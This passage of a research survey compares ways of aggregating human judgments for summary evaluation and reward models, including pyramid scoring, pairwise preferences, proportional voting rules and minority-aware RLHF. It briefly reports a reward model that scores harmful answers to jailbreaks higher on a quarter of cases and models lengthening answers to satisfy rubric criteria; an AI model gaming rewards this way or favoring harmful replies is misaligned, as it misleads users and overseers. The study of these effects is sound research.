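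The Bradley-Terry fit can also go wrong even when every majority prefers the option with the higher average value. In an example by Siththaranjan and colleagues, option A has a value of 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest. Option B has a value of 3 for 90% of people and 1 for the rest, and option C has a value of 2 for everyone. The average values are 6 for A, 2.8 for B and 2 for C. A beats both B and C with 60% of the votes, but B beats C with 90%. Each option's vote shares from its two comparisons add up to 1.2 for A, 1.3 for B and 0.5 for C, so B gets the highest reward.

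Siththaranjan and colleagues also studied hidden context in a real dataset. Annotators had judged half of its comparisons by which answer was more helpful and honest, and the other half by which was less harmful. They trained one reward model on each half and one on both, without telling the combined model which standard applied to which comparison. They then tested the models on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer:

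| Training data | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Picks the more helpful answer to an ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model kept most of the accuracy on helpfulness but still scored the harmful answer higher on a quarter of the jailbreaks. The disagreement here is between two sets of instructions rather than two groups of people, but the reward model has to combine it in the same way.

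### When the Borda count misses a compromise

The Borda count has a reputation for choosing compromises, as it does with red in the color example. But it uses only the order of people's preferences, so it can miss a compromise that most people would barely notice giving way to. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, construct such a case. With concrete numbers, it could look like this for three readers and three answers:

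| Answer | Value to reader 1 | Value to reader 2 | Value to reader 3 | Total value | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 4 |
| B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3 |

C is nobody's first choice but has the highest total value. Choosing C over A would lower the value for each of the first two readers by only 0.1 and raise it for the third by 0.5. In a ranking, each of these differences counts as one place.

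In the original example, the "voters" are types of request, and the model can't tell them apart, so it must use the same strategy for all of them. Zhao and colleagues prove a more general result for models that face many more requests than they have strategies. For any algorithm that learns from the preferences, there is some goal on which the trained model falls short of the best possible one. The gap can be a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies, even with unlimited, error-free comparisons.

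Adding a few numerical ratings to the pairwise preferences can help a lot. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting rule that keeps the loss within a constant factor, and the number of ratings it needs grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of options. Annotators could, for example, flag especially bad answers or say how strongly they prefer one answer to another. Pyramid weights, like pairwise preferences, don't record how strong a preference is.

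## Which method measures quality better when both are tried on the same texts?

In a fair test, some people would write references, others would compare the same answers in pairs, and both results would be checked against something independent, such as how well readers can use each answer. No published experiment seems to do all of this. Most experiments treat one kind of human judgment as correct and measure how closely the other matches it, so the choice of standard affects which method looks better.

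### Early comparisons with overall ratings

For DUC 2005, two NIST assessors rated summaries from 25 systems on a scale of 1 to 5 for how well they answered the request. Nenkova and colleagues compared each system's average rating over 20 topics with its average pyramid score:

| Correlation with | First assessor | Second assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Original pyramid score | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Modified pyramid score | 0.81 | 0.90 |
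| ROUGE-2 (shared pairs of words) | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| The other assessor | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The modified pyramid score agreed with the assessors about as well as they agreed with each other. But ROUGE-2 did just as well, so these correlations are weak evidence that matching meanings measures quality better than counting shared words, at least for ranking systems over many topics.

In overall ratings and pairwise comparisons, judges give a single verdict on a whole summary. Shapira and colleagues argue that such verdicts are far more subjective than the many small decisions behind a pyramid score. When they had online workers check eight systems' summaries a second time, the systems' scores changed by 10% on average, compared with 24% in an earlier crowdsourced experiment with overall ratings.

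They also report that on the 2006 data, their simplified pyramid correlated with the original pyramid at 0.74, compared with 0.60 for experts' overall ratings. This comparison favors the simplified pyramid because the standard is another pyramid. The repeat experiment is better evidence, but it reused the same list of facts, so anything the reference writers left out was missing both times.

### Choosing between sentences

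*Estimating Summary Quality with Pairwise Preferences* (Zopf, 2018) replaced references with comparisons between pairs of sentences from the source articles. An annotator chose the sentence with the more important information, for example "Donald Trump won the election and became president" over a sentence about Congress certifying the results. Zopf fitted a Bradley-Terry model to 200 choices per topic to score every sentence. Each choice also counted, with less weight, toward similar sentences. A new summary's score is the average score of the source sentences most similar to the summary's sentences, with a deduction for repetition.

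Zopf tested this on four topics from DUC 2004 and four from the 2009 Text Analysis Conference (TAC), the successor to DUC. The table shows how often each method ranked two summaries in the same order as human ratings of their information content. Guessing would give 0.50.

| Method | DUC 2004 | TAC 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Best version of ROUGE | 0.651 | 0.674 |
| 200 human choices per topic | 0.673 | 0.688 |
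| 1,000 choices simulated from pyramid data | not available | 0.709 |
| Pyramid score | not available | 0.715 |

Zopf simulated each choice by adding up the weights of the content units in each sentence and picking the sentence with the higher total. The results were almost as good as the pyramid's own, so turning the weights into comparisons lost little. The human choices did slightly worse, but a difference of 0.027 on only four topics doesn't establish that references are better.

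The difference in time is much larger. The 200 comparisons took about 53 minutes per topic. Zopf cites a report that each DUC 2005 reference took five hours to write, or 20 hours for a set of four. Those references were 250 words long, so shorter ones should take less time. But even at one hour each, writing four references would take more than four times as long as the comparisons, not counting the time needed to identify the content units.

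Like pyramid scoring, comparing sentences in isolation can't detect when two facts are useful only together, because a sentence gets the same score whatever else the summary says.

### When ratings and content scores diverge

Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) found a much sharper conflict in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*. They had online workers evaluate 12 systems' summaries of 100 news articles in four ways. Three were ratings from 1 to 5: how good the summary seemed without the article, how well it covered the article's important information, and how similar it was to a reference. For the fourth, workers checked which content units from the reference the summary contained, and the score penalized summaries longer than the reference. Workers rated all of an article's summaries together, but they didn't pick the better of two.

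The correlations across the 12 systems were:

| Method | Coverage rating | Content-unit score | Summary length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating without the article | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| Coverage rating | 1.00 | −0.09 | 0.88 |
| Similarity to the reference | −0.25 | 0.76 | −0.55 |

Ratings of how well the summaries covered the articles were nearly the same as ratings by people who hadn't seen the articles, and both were higher for longer summaries. Liu and colleagues suspect the workers' general preferences influenced their coverage ratings. In a small follow-up with four annotators, a person's coverage ratings correlated at 0.40 with their own ratings without the article, but at only 0.19 with other people's coverage ratings.

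In a second comparison, GPT-3 had the highest coverage rating of four systems but the lowest content-unit score. The human-written references had a lower coverage rating than all four systems.

This is a serious problem for overall ratings, but it doesn't prove the content scores were right. Each article had one reference, and all units had equal weight, so the scores didn't measure consensus about importance. Resembling a reference that readers disliked also may not make a summary good. Liu and colleagues chose the strength of the length penalty to remove the correlation between score and length, which makes a low correlation with length-driven ratings more likely. With only 12 systems, a measured correlation of −0.09 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5.

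Workers agreed much more about content units (an alpha of 0.76) than about coverage (0.22). But whoever wrote the reference had already made the more subjective decision about which facts belong in a summary.

Readers sometimes rate human-written summaries above model-written ones. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), human annotators found human summaries more informative and more faithful to the source than those of five language models. The human summaries also won 70% to 95% of comparisons when the models were the judges, excluding each model's judgments of its own summaries.

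### Five thousand votes on search answers

The largest direct comparison is *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2025). It uses votes from Search Arena, a site where people ask a question, read answers from two AI systems with web search, and choose the better answer or declare a tie. The analysis covers the 5,103 conversations that had only one question.

For each question, GPT-4.1 listed an average of about 12.5 nuggets from the two answers and the web pages they drew on, then checked each answer against the list. The score gave vital and okay nuggets equal weight and included credit for partial support. Two scores within 0.07 of each other counted as a tie.

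When people preferred model A, the nugget score agreed in 938 of 1,714 cases (54.7%). When they preferred model B, it agreed in 924 of 1,761 (52.5%). This sounds barely better than a coin toss, but a nugget score can also produce a tie. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues report 817 outright contradictions, which leaves 796 ties among the 3,475 votes with a winner. They also had GPT-4.1 compare the answers directly:

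| Compared with the voter's choice | Nugget score | GPT-4.1's direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner | 1,862 (53.6%) | 2,298 (66.1%) |
| Tie | 796 (22.9%) | 75 (2.2%) |
| Opposite winner | 817 (23.5%) | 1,102 (31.7%) |

Without the ties, the nugget score matched the voter 69.5% of the time and the direct comparison 67.6%. The direct comparison therefore agreed with voters more often overall mainly because it almost never ended in a tie. But the comparisons that ended in ties were probably the hardest, so the higher percentage without them doesn't make the nugget score the better measure.

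The number of ties depends on the threshold. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues tried several values and chose 0.07 because it split the nugget verdicts most evenly among model A, model B and a tie in cases where people had declared a tie. The nugget verdict was therefore also a tie in only about a third of those cases. Ties are common in such data, making up 30% to 40% of the votes in three collections according to *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025).

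Even a perfect scoring method couldn't match every voter, because people disagree. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), experts comparing the same pairs of research reports agreed with each other 71.4% of the time. A model trained on their choices could exceed that rate, though the paper treats it as a practical upper limit. If each pair had one correct answer and all the experts made independent errors at the same rate, each expert would be right about 83% of the time, and a model that was always right would match each expert just as often.

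### Why voters and nuggets disagree

Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues suggest that some contradictions arise because a question has several reasonable interpretations. One user typed only "Potatoes". Model A wrote about their history and nutritional value, and model B wrote about varieties and how to cook them. A got the higher nugget score, but the user preferred B. Contradictions occurred in 19% of ambiguous questions and 18% of those with several parts, compared with 15% of questions that required a lot of knowledge. This explanation is plausible, but there were only 196 ambiguous questions, so a four-point difference could easily be chance.

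The rate also varied by language, from 13% for French to 20% for German. German-speaking users declared fewer ties, so more of their votes could conflict with the nugget scores. The software may also handle German less well.

Some voters may have cared about things that nuggets don't measure, such as fluency, organization, tables or citations. *Search Arena* (2025), which describes the data, found that people tended to prefer answers with more citations, even when the cited pages didn't support the claims. *SurveyLens* (2026) concludes that experts were partly influenced by headings and section titles when they compared the content of long literature surveys. A vote can therefore reflect real differences in readability that aren't part of a nugget score, as well as superficial features that shouldn't be part of one.

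A bigger limitation of the experiment as a test of pyramid scoring is that no person wrote a reference, and no weight depended on how many people would include a fact. Agreement was practically the same (54.8% and 52.4%) when GPT-4.1 made its lists from the two answers without any web pages. The results show that people often prefer the answer with more of the available facts, but not whether they prefer the facts that many writers would choose.

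*RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026) describes a smaller experiment with a very different result. It compared reports from two systems on 17 topics, and on 13 of them assessors preferred the system that covered fewer rubric items. That system's reports were shorter on 15 topics and easier to read on all 17. By a standard formula, they required about 16 years of schooling, compared with 22 for the other system's reports. Readability may explain the preference, but a comparison of two systems can't separate it from their other differences. People preferred the longer text in the study by Liu and colleagues, but this experiment shows that they don't always do so.

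### Lawyers try both methods

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, avoided using either method as the standard by creating texts of different quality. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write excellent, good and intermediate versions of 30 pieces of legal work. The prompts varied six qualities, including analytical depth, completeness and nuance. For each task, a lawyer either scored all three versions with an expert-written rubric or compared them in pairs. In total, 51 lawyers took part:

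| Measure | Pairwise comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-quality version wins | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Correlation with the intended order, after pooling the lawyers' judgments | 0.91 | 0.15 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

Pooling judgments makes a moderate difference in accuracy look much larger. Each pair of quality levels on a task had about 17 judgments. If each judgment is right 67% of the time, the majority of 17 is right about 93% of the time. If each judgment is right 54% of the time, the majority is right only 64% of the time.

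The rubrics may have missed the qualities that the prompts changed. When two versions were compared on a single criterion, they got the same number of points about three-quarters of the time. For instance, a rubric can check whether a memo mentions a deadline without measuring the quality of its reasoning about that deadline.

Length also affected the pairwise results, because the better versions were usually longer. Yang and colleagues collected 300 more comparisons after reversing which version was longer, and they estimate that length accounts for about 66% of the above-chance preference for better versions. Removing that share would reduce the success rate from 66.9% to about 56%, barely above the rubric's 54.2%. This adjustment may be too large, since a good legal analysis often needs more space, and length may raise rubric scores too. Still, the lead of pairwise comparisons is less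 secure than the pooled correlations suggest.

Comparisons also seem to produce more agreement than ratings. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts judged the same paintings both ways. Agreement among their rankings, on a scale where 1 means identical, was 0.80 when they compared pairs and 0.70 when they gave ratings from 1 to 5. So pairwise choices may not be as unstable as Shapira and colleagues found overall ratings to be, even though both require a single verdict.

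Language models can also apply rubrics without some of the biases seen in pairwise judging. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that its model judges didn't favor longer answers or answers from their own model family, although it tested family bias with only one model per family. Training on rubric scores can still make answers longer, even if the judge has no length bias. In the medical rubric experiments described earlier, models learned to write much longer answers because these met more criteria.

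### Comparing the rewards

Research on training has compared rubrics with preferences, but the rubrics usually come from language models rather than from several people's references.

Some of these studies first test how well a reward predicts human choices. In *Open Rubric System* (2026), a large language model compared answers using rubrics that it wrote for each pair. It predicted 82.3% of preferences in a Chinese test set, while the best openly available reward model trained on preferences predicted 79.6%. *From Relevance to Utility* (2026) used 2,000 human comparisons of search results to find out which parts of a rubric help:

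| Judge's instructions | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| No rubric | 68.7% |
| Full rubric | 79.3% |
| Full rubric with equal weights | 79.0% |
| Rubric without negative criteria | 72.8% |

The weights made a difference of about six pairs in 2,000, which fits the finding by Gunjal and colleagues that importance labels didn't improve training. But the weights didn't come from reference counts in either study.

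*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) used model-written checklists for 130,000 instructions to decide which answers were better, then trained Qwen2.5-7B on those preferences. Scores on three benchmarks rose by a relative 5% to 7%, while other kinds of AI feedback had mixed results.

*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which is by a different team from *JudgmentBench*, has the most controlled training comparison. The researchers trained the same small model to write research reports, using the same prompts, rubrics and judge model, and varied only how they turned the judge's verdicts into a reward. They either scored each answer separately, compared all pairs of the eight answers to a prompt, or held knockout tournaments among the eight. The table shows scores on a benchmark of research reports after one and two passes through the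 training data. The untrained model scored 32.1.

| Source of the reward | First pass | Second pass |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score per answer | 38.6 | 32.1 |
| Separate scores for each criterion | 42.8 | 41.2 |
| Separate scores, rescaled criterion by criterion | 40.6 | 50.7 |
| Win rate over all pairs | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Best tournament | 52.3 | 55.1 |

Comparing answers helped early in training, but after the second pass, rescaled criterion scores did as well as comparing all pairs. Training took 89 hours with the pairwise reward, compared with an average of 11 hours when the judge scored answers separately.

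The tournament results look better than they should, because each figure is the best of ten settings on the same benchmark. After the second pass, scores across the ten settings ranged from 46.0 to 55.1. The same model supplied the rewards and graded the final reports. Since every reward used the same rubrics, the experiment tests whether a judge should see answers together or separately, not whether content lists or human preferences are better rewards.

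### What each method can detect

An answer can get nearly every detail right and still fail to answer the question. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) removed or falsified the most important fact in answers to 6,733 questions. For example, an altered answer might list facts about the planets but say there are nine. One common measure, the share of an answer's claims that a trusted source supports, stayed about the same when the key fact was removed and dropped by only 5% to 7% when it was falsified.

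Pyramid weights could make a missing key fact more visible in the score. If a list has 12 equally weighted facts, omitting the key one lowers the score by 8% of the total. If all five references include that fact and only one includes each of the other 11, omitting it lowers the score by 5/16 of the total, or 31%. Someone comparing two answers would probably notice if the key fact was missing, but might not notice if it was false.

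The following table compares a pyramid based on several written references with pairwise preferences between whole answers:

| | Pyramid scoring | Pairwise preferences |
|---|---|---|
| What people do | Write references, identify units, and check new answers (software can do the last two) | Read two answers and choose one |
| Human effort | Up to 5 hours per reference; Shapira and colleagues paid about $5 per summary for checking | About 2 minutes per comparison of legal texts |
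| Missing facts | Identifies each one | Shows only which answer won |
| Style | Ignores it | Includes it, along with biases toward length or citations |
| Combinations of facts | Misses them, because it adds units separately | Can reflect them, because people judge the whole answer |
| Strength of feeling | Misses it | Misses it, unless people also give ratings |
| Content nobody wrote down | Gives no credit until a reference includes it | Can reward it when it appears in one of the answers |

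## Can the aggregation rule be changed so that minority judgments count?

In the drug-trial example, pyramid scoring and a reward model trained on comparisons both favor a four-fact summary with the main result (S) and the cost facts (C1 to C3), although four of the ten writers chose side effects (H1 to H3) instead of costs. Other voting rules, applied to the same judgments, can reward a summary that mixes costs and side effects. But none of these rules separates insights from errors, so any change that raises the reward for including side effects also raises the reward for including mistakes.

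### Less credit for each additional fact

Proportional approval voting, which Thorvald Thiele proposed in 1895, gives a reference 1 point for the first fact it shares with the text, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on. A reference that shares four facts therefore contributes about 2.08 points (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4).

| Text | From 6 cost writers | From 4 side-effect writers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
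| S, C1, C2, C3 | 12.5 | 4.0 | 16.5 |
| S, C1, C2, H1 | 11.0 | 6.0 | 17.0 |
| S, C1, H1, H2 | 9.0 | 7.3 | 16.3 |
| S, H1, H2, H3 | 6.0 | 8.3 | 14.3 |

Replacing C3 with H1 lowers the score from each of the six cost writers by 1/4 of a point, or 1.5 in total, and raises the score from each of the four side-effect writers by 1/2, or 2 in total, so one side effect is included. It would be left out if only three of the ten writers were side-effect writers, because they must have written more than a third of the references for a side effect to be included.

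Aziz and colleagues prove that this rule satisfies *extended justified representation*. With n references and room for k facts, this means that if a group of at least ℓ × n/k references share the same ℓ facts, at least one reference in the group must have ℓ or more of its facts in the text. They also prove that any other series of credits starting with 1 violates this guarantee for some set of references.

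The all-cost summary meets this guarantee, as it met the basic one, because S counts as the side-effect writers' one fact. H1 is included only because the mixed text scores higher. If the developer required S separately and applied the rule to the other three places, the guarantee would ensure that a side effect is included, and those writers would need only a quarter of the references, instead of a third, for a higher score.

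This rule is easy to use as a reward because the program only needs a list of which references include each unit and doesn't have to identify blocs of writers. Finding the best set of facts from a long list can be impractically slow, but training only requires scoring each answer the model writes. Average coverage falls slightly, from 2.8 facts per writer to 2.6.

Diminishing credit also gives careless references more influence. Suppose an eleventh writer summarizes the wrong article and shares no facts with the others. Under plain counting, each of that writer's facts has weight 1, while a cost fact has weight 6. With diminishing credit, the first fact from the wrong article is still worth 1, but the fourth cost fact is worth only 6 × 1/4 = 1.5. In a longer summary that already included six cost facts, a seventh would add only 6/7 of a point, less than the fact from the wrong article.

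### When writers leave things out on purpose

Diminishing credit can reward a writer for omitting a fact that is sure to be selected anyway. *Trading Proportionality for Strategic Robustness in Multi-Winner Approval Voting* (Sinay and Gonen, 2026) studies how much a voter must know about the other ballots before such an omission is safe, meaning that it might help and can't hurt. With ten writers and four places for facts, the results imply that knowing one other reference is never enough, but knowing three can be. Plain counting doesn't have this problem, because removing a fact from a reference never helps the facts that remain.

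Suppose all four side-effect writers omit S because they expect the other six to include it. The texts with one and two side effects then tie at 15 points, so the writers might get a second side effect into the summary. But S then has no more support than a cost fact, and a text with C1, C2, C3 and H1 also scores 15. Omitting S could therefore produce a summary that leaves out whether the drug worked.

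Sinay and Gonen propose a family of rules between proportional approval voting and plain counting. The jth shared fact earns:

d ÷ (j + d − 1)

Setting d = 1 gives credits of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, while a very large d gives every fact nearly full credit. As d grows, a manipulator has to know more ballots, but a group has to be d times as large before the basic guarantee of one shared fact applies. In the drug trial, H1 beats C3 only if d is less than 3. With d = 2, the rule is still only guaranteed to be safe from writers who know one other reference. With d = 3, it is guaranteed to be safe from writers who know two, but H1 and C3 tie. The side-effect writers are therefore too small a group to keep their secure place once d is large enough to add protection.

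These results are purely theoretical. A simpler defense would be to keep the writers apart and not tell them how the score works, although each writer can still guess that the others will mention the main result.

### Proportional lists of opinions

Researchers have used language models to apply similar guarantees to free text, though not to train a model. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) describes a process that condensed the opinions of 100 people into five statements. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) replaces the fixed number of statements with a word limit that the participants share equally.

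For example, with 80 drug reviews and a limit of 160 words, each reviewer controls two words, so a 20-word statement needs ten supporters. GPT-4o writes candidate statements for groups of similar reviewers and predicts how well each statement would satisfy each reviewer. If the most popular candidate has enough supporters for its length, the program adds it to the list and removes the supporters whose words it used. At first, reviewers count as supporters only if their predicted satisfaction is high, but the program gradually lowers this threshold.

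The table compares this method with giving GPT-4o all the texts and asking for a proportional list. Satisfaction runs from 1 to 6. A violation is a test statement that would have fit within a group's share of the list and that the group would have clearly preferred to what it got.

| Texts | Satisfaction, new method | Satisfaction, simple request | Violations, new method | Violations, simple request |
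|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth control reviews, all ratings | 3.42 | 2.76 | 0.19 | 0.65 |
| Birth control reviews, extreme and middle ratings | 3.87 | 3.10 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| Obesity drug reviews | 3.39 | 2.75 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| Ideas for improving a city | 3.54 | 3.06 | 0.05 | 0.13 |

Violations are fractions of the statements tested. The improvement is consistent, but GPT-4o also estimated the satisfaction scores, using different instructions, and none of the original reviewers rated the lists. The output is also a list of statements that may contradict one another. That works well for opinions but less well for a trial summary, which must make sense as a single text.

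### Helping the worst-off reader

A *max-min* rule scores a text by the number of facts it shares with the writer it matches least. In the drug trial, the all-cost summary shares only one fact with each side-effect writer, so it scores 1. Both mixed texts score 2. The text with C1, C2, H1 and H2 also scores 2, even though it omits the main result, so the rule needs a tiebreaker. If ties go to the text with the most shared facts in total, the winner is again the text with S, C1, C2 and H1.

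This rule ignores how many people are in each group, so the result would be the same with nine cost writers and one side-effect writer. That protects very small minorities, but it also gives a careless reference a lot of influence. If the tenth writer summarized the wrong article, the best text would take two of its four facts from that summary. Diminishing credit would exclude all of that summary's facts, since the third cost fact would still be worth 9/4 points.

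Averaging within each bloc before looking for the worst-off bloc would reduce this risk, but someone then has to identify the blocs. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, infer them from pairwise preferences. They start with several reward models, then repeatedly assign each annotator to the model that best predicts that person's choices and retrain each model on its annotators' choices. They then train the language model on the reward of whichever bloc is currently worst off.

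When two simulated groups were equally large, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices with 70% accuracy. When the first group was ten times as large, accuracy for the second group fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing.

They then trained Tulu2-7B, an open language model, for three pairs of groups. The table shows how often GPT-4, applying each group's preferences, chose the trained model's answers over the original model's. In each cell, the second number is for the group that was outnumbered in the 10:1 condition.

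| Pair of groups | Max-min | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 57.5% / 60.0% | 56.0% / 52.0% | 55.1% / 45.1% |
| Second | 54.5% / 56.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.0% / 46.0% |
| Third | 57.8% / 55.6% | 55.9% / 52.6% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

Training on the 10:1 mixture gave the minority worse answers than no training. The max-min method learned from 30 simulated people in each group, so the fairest comparison is with the single reward for equal groups. In that comparison, the second group gained between 2 and 8 points and the first group lost nothing. With only 50 test prompts, gains of this size could be partly due to chance.

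The groups' wishes may also have been fairly compatible. In a smaller experiment with GPT-2, one group wanted positive movie reviews and the other wanted short ones, and a review can easily be both. The two blocs in the drug trial, however, compete for the same three places, so one can gain only if the other loses. The blocs would also be harder to infer, because someone who writes one reference for one prompt reveals much less about their preferences than someone who makes many comparisons.

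### Maximal lotteries favor the majority

The next two methods let the model give different answers to the same prompt. A *lottery* assigns a probability to each possible answer. We compare two lotteries by drawing one answer from each and letting everyone vote between the two answers. A *maximal lottery* is one that doesn't lose on average to any other lottery.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend maximal lotteries for training language models. They prove that *Nash learning from human feedback* approximates a maximal lottery. This method trains a model to write answers that no competing model can beat on average. In their example of circular preferences among three colors, each color gets a probability of one-third. Maximal lotteries also resist distortion by near-duplicate options, unlike the Borda count.

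But when one option beats every other by majority vote, the method gives it a probability of 1. In the drug trial, the all-cost summary beats each of the others by six votes to four, so the model would always produce it. A split of 51 to 49 would give the same result. The method doesn't require knowing the blocs and doesn't lower average satisfaction below the pyramid's 2.8, but it does nothing for the side-effect writers.

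That is consistent with the method's goal, which is to make the model respect majorities. Maura-Rivero and colleagues report that in controlled experiments their method did this more reliably than ordinary RLHF. People who worry that RLHF neglects minorities need a different remedy.

### A share of the outputs

*Population-proportional alignment* aims to give each bloc's favorite answer a share of the outputs that reflects the bloc's size. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, estimate these shares from pairwise preferences. If an answer wins only 40% of the votes against some rival, it can be the favorite of at most 40% of people. Their method therefore finds each answer's worst result against any rival and makes the answer's probability proportional to it:

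| Text | Favorite of | Worst result | Share of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, C1, C2, C3 | 60% | 60% | 33% |
| S, C1, C2, H1 | 0% | 40% | 22% |
| S, C1, H1, H2 | 0% | 40% | 22% |
| S, H1, H2, H3 | 40% | 40% | 22% |

If the first and last texts were the only options, their shares would be exactly 60% and 40%. The compromise texts take probability from both favorites because the votes don't show that nobody ranks a compromise first. Different populations can produce the same vote shares, so no method that uses only pairwise preferences can match the blocs' sizes in every case.

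The references contain the missing information, since they show what each person would write. Training a model to imitate the ten references, instead of maximizing a reward, should lead it to write about 60% cost summaries and 40% side-effect summaries. Scoring each answer against one randomly chosen reference wouldn't have this effect, because the average reward would still be the pyramid score and the all-cost summary would still be the best choice.

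People could still manipulate the method. If the side-effect writers pretended to like the two compromise texts least, their favorite's share would rise from 22% to 40%. A bound that Kim and colleagues prove implies that no lie could raise it further. Lying might not be worthwhile, because the average number of facts these writers share with the output would fall from 2.3 to 2.2.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 movies. They measured proportionality by dividing each group's share of the outputs by its share of the population and taking the lowest result. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means that at least one group's favorite never appears.

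| Method | Chance that a person prefers the recommendation to a random movie | Proportionality |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 77.8% | 0 |
| Nash learning | 77.1% | 0 |
| Population-proportional | 59.9% | 0.49 |

Proportionality has a large drawback here. The method has a setting that allows intermediate results, giving more weight to answers that do well in every vote.

They also trained Qwen2.5-3B and compared it with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. When simulated people had different favorite colors, proportionality rose from 0.00 to 0.09, and the chance of beating the original model's answer (the win rate) fell from 86% to 62%. Proportionality rose from 0.38 to 0.50 for groups that wanted different writing styles, with almost no loss in win rate, and barely changed (0.13 to 0.14) for groups that wanted different levels of expertise.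 GPT-4.1 both made the comparisons and classified the outputs in the last two tests, so those results contain some noise. The method can work on a language model, but the worst-served group may still get only a small part of its share.

### One balanced answer or several one-sided ones?

Diminishing credit puts both views in one answer, while population-proportional alignment spreads them over many answers. The two methods can give similar averages. If the model writes the all-cost summary 60% of the time and the all-side-effects summary 40% of the time, its output contains an average of 2.2 of a side-effect writer's facts, whereas the mixed summary always contains two.

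The difference matters a lot to someone who asks only once. With one-sided answers, a patient has a 60% chance of reading nothing about side effects and can't tell from the answer that anything is missing. With the mixed summary, every patient reads about one side effect. So balance within each answer seems better when an omission can do harm and the facts are compatible.

Balancing the options across answers makes more sense when combining them in one answer would spoil them, as with a color or the plot of a story. It also helps people who ask for several versions and choose among them.

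### A pyramid for each kind of reader

The blocs in the drug trial differ because they are writing for different people, not because they disagree about the trial. A developer could build one pyramid from the six cost references and another from the four side-effect references, state the reader's purpose in each training prompt, and score the answer with the matching pyramid. Once the model is trained, the user would have to say who the answer is for, or the model would have to ask.

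The table compares the outcomes if readers want the same facts as the writers:

| Rule | Facts for a cost reader | Facts for a side-effect reader | Average | Tests on language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid scoring | 4 | 1 | 2.8 | No known test with reference counts as the reward |
| Diminishing credit | 3 | 2 | 2.6 | Selecting statements, not training |
| Max-min, with tiebreaker | 3 | 2 | 2.6 | Training on pairwise preferences |
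| Maximal lottery | 4 | 1 | 2.8 | Training on pairwise preferences |
| Population-proportional, all four texts | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.5 | Training on pairwise preferences |
| Separate pyramids | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | No known test |

Separate pyramids do much better because they remove the competition for space, but only if the model identifies the reader correctly often enough. If it does so with probability q, a reader gets 1 + 3q facts on average. This is better than the mixed summary for a cost reader if q is above two-thirds, and for a side-effect reader if q is above one-third. When the model can't tell which kind of reader it has, it could use the mixed summary.

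Splitting the references also makes each pyramid less stable, because it is built from fewer of them. If each kind of reader needs four or five references, ten kinds need 40 to 50 per prompt. Fewer may be enough when the writers have a clear purpose, as the close agreement within Pichert and Anderson's burglar and homebuyer groups suggests. A developer who assigns purposes before the writing starts doesn't have to infer blocs afterward.

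Describing the reader to an existing reward model probably isn't enough. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found that reward models match the opinions of several demographic groups poorly and can reward harmful stereotypes, and that prompting them to take a group's point of view didn't overcome these problems. This suggests that each pyramid needs references from people who read for its purpose or know such readers well. Splitting by purpose is also safer than splitting by demographic group, since a patient of any age may want to know about side effects.

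### What a single reward can represent

Without separate pyramids, one reward function has to serve everyone. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a model trained on a single pooled reward falls short of what is best for a group by at least a minimum amount, which grows as the group becomes smaller and its preferences more distinct.

Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) ask in *The End Justifies the Mean* how well one fixed scoring rule can represent a population over many decisions. The rule ranks items by a weighted sum of their numerical features, and each group has its own weights for those features. Their standard is that a group with 40% of the people should agree with the ranking on at least 40% of all pairs of items.

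If two groups want exact opposites, averaging their weights ranks everything as the majority does, and the minority agrees with none of the ranking. Baharav and colleagues instead treat each group's weights as a direction and choose the direction that minimizes the sum of squared angles to them, with larger groups counting more. They prove that this *angular mean* meets their standard in the long run if the items are spread evenly in all directions.

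Suppose there are two features, and the preferences of a 60% group and a 40% group point 170 degrees apart. Agreement falls steadily from 100% at an angle of 0 degrees to 0% at 180:

| Rule | Angle from the majority | Majority agrees | Minority agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 19° | 90% | 16% |
| Angular mean | 68° | 62% | 43% |

The guarantee holds only on average over many decisions. Baharav and colleagues prove that no fixed rule of this kind can meet it in every batch of items, though the gap shrinks quickly as batches get larger. The guarantee is also weak for minorities, because a random ranking would agree with everyone on half of the pairs.

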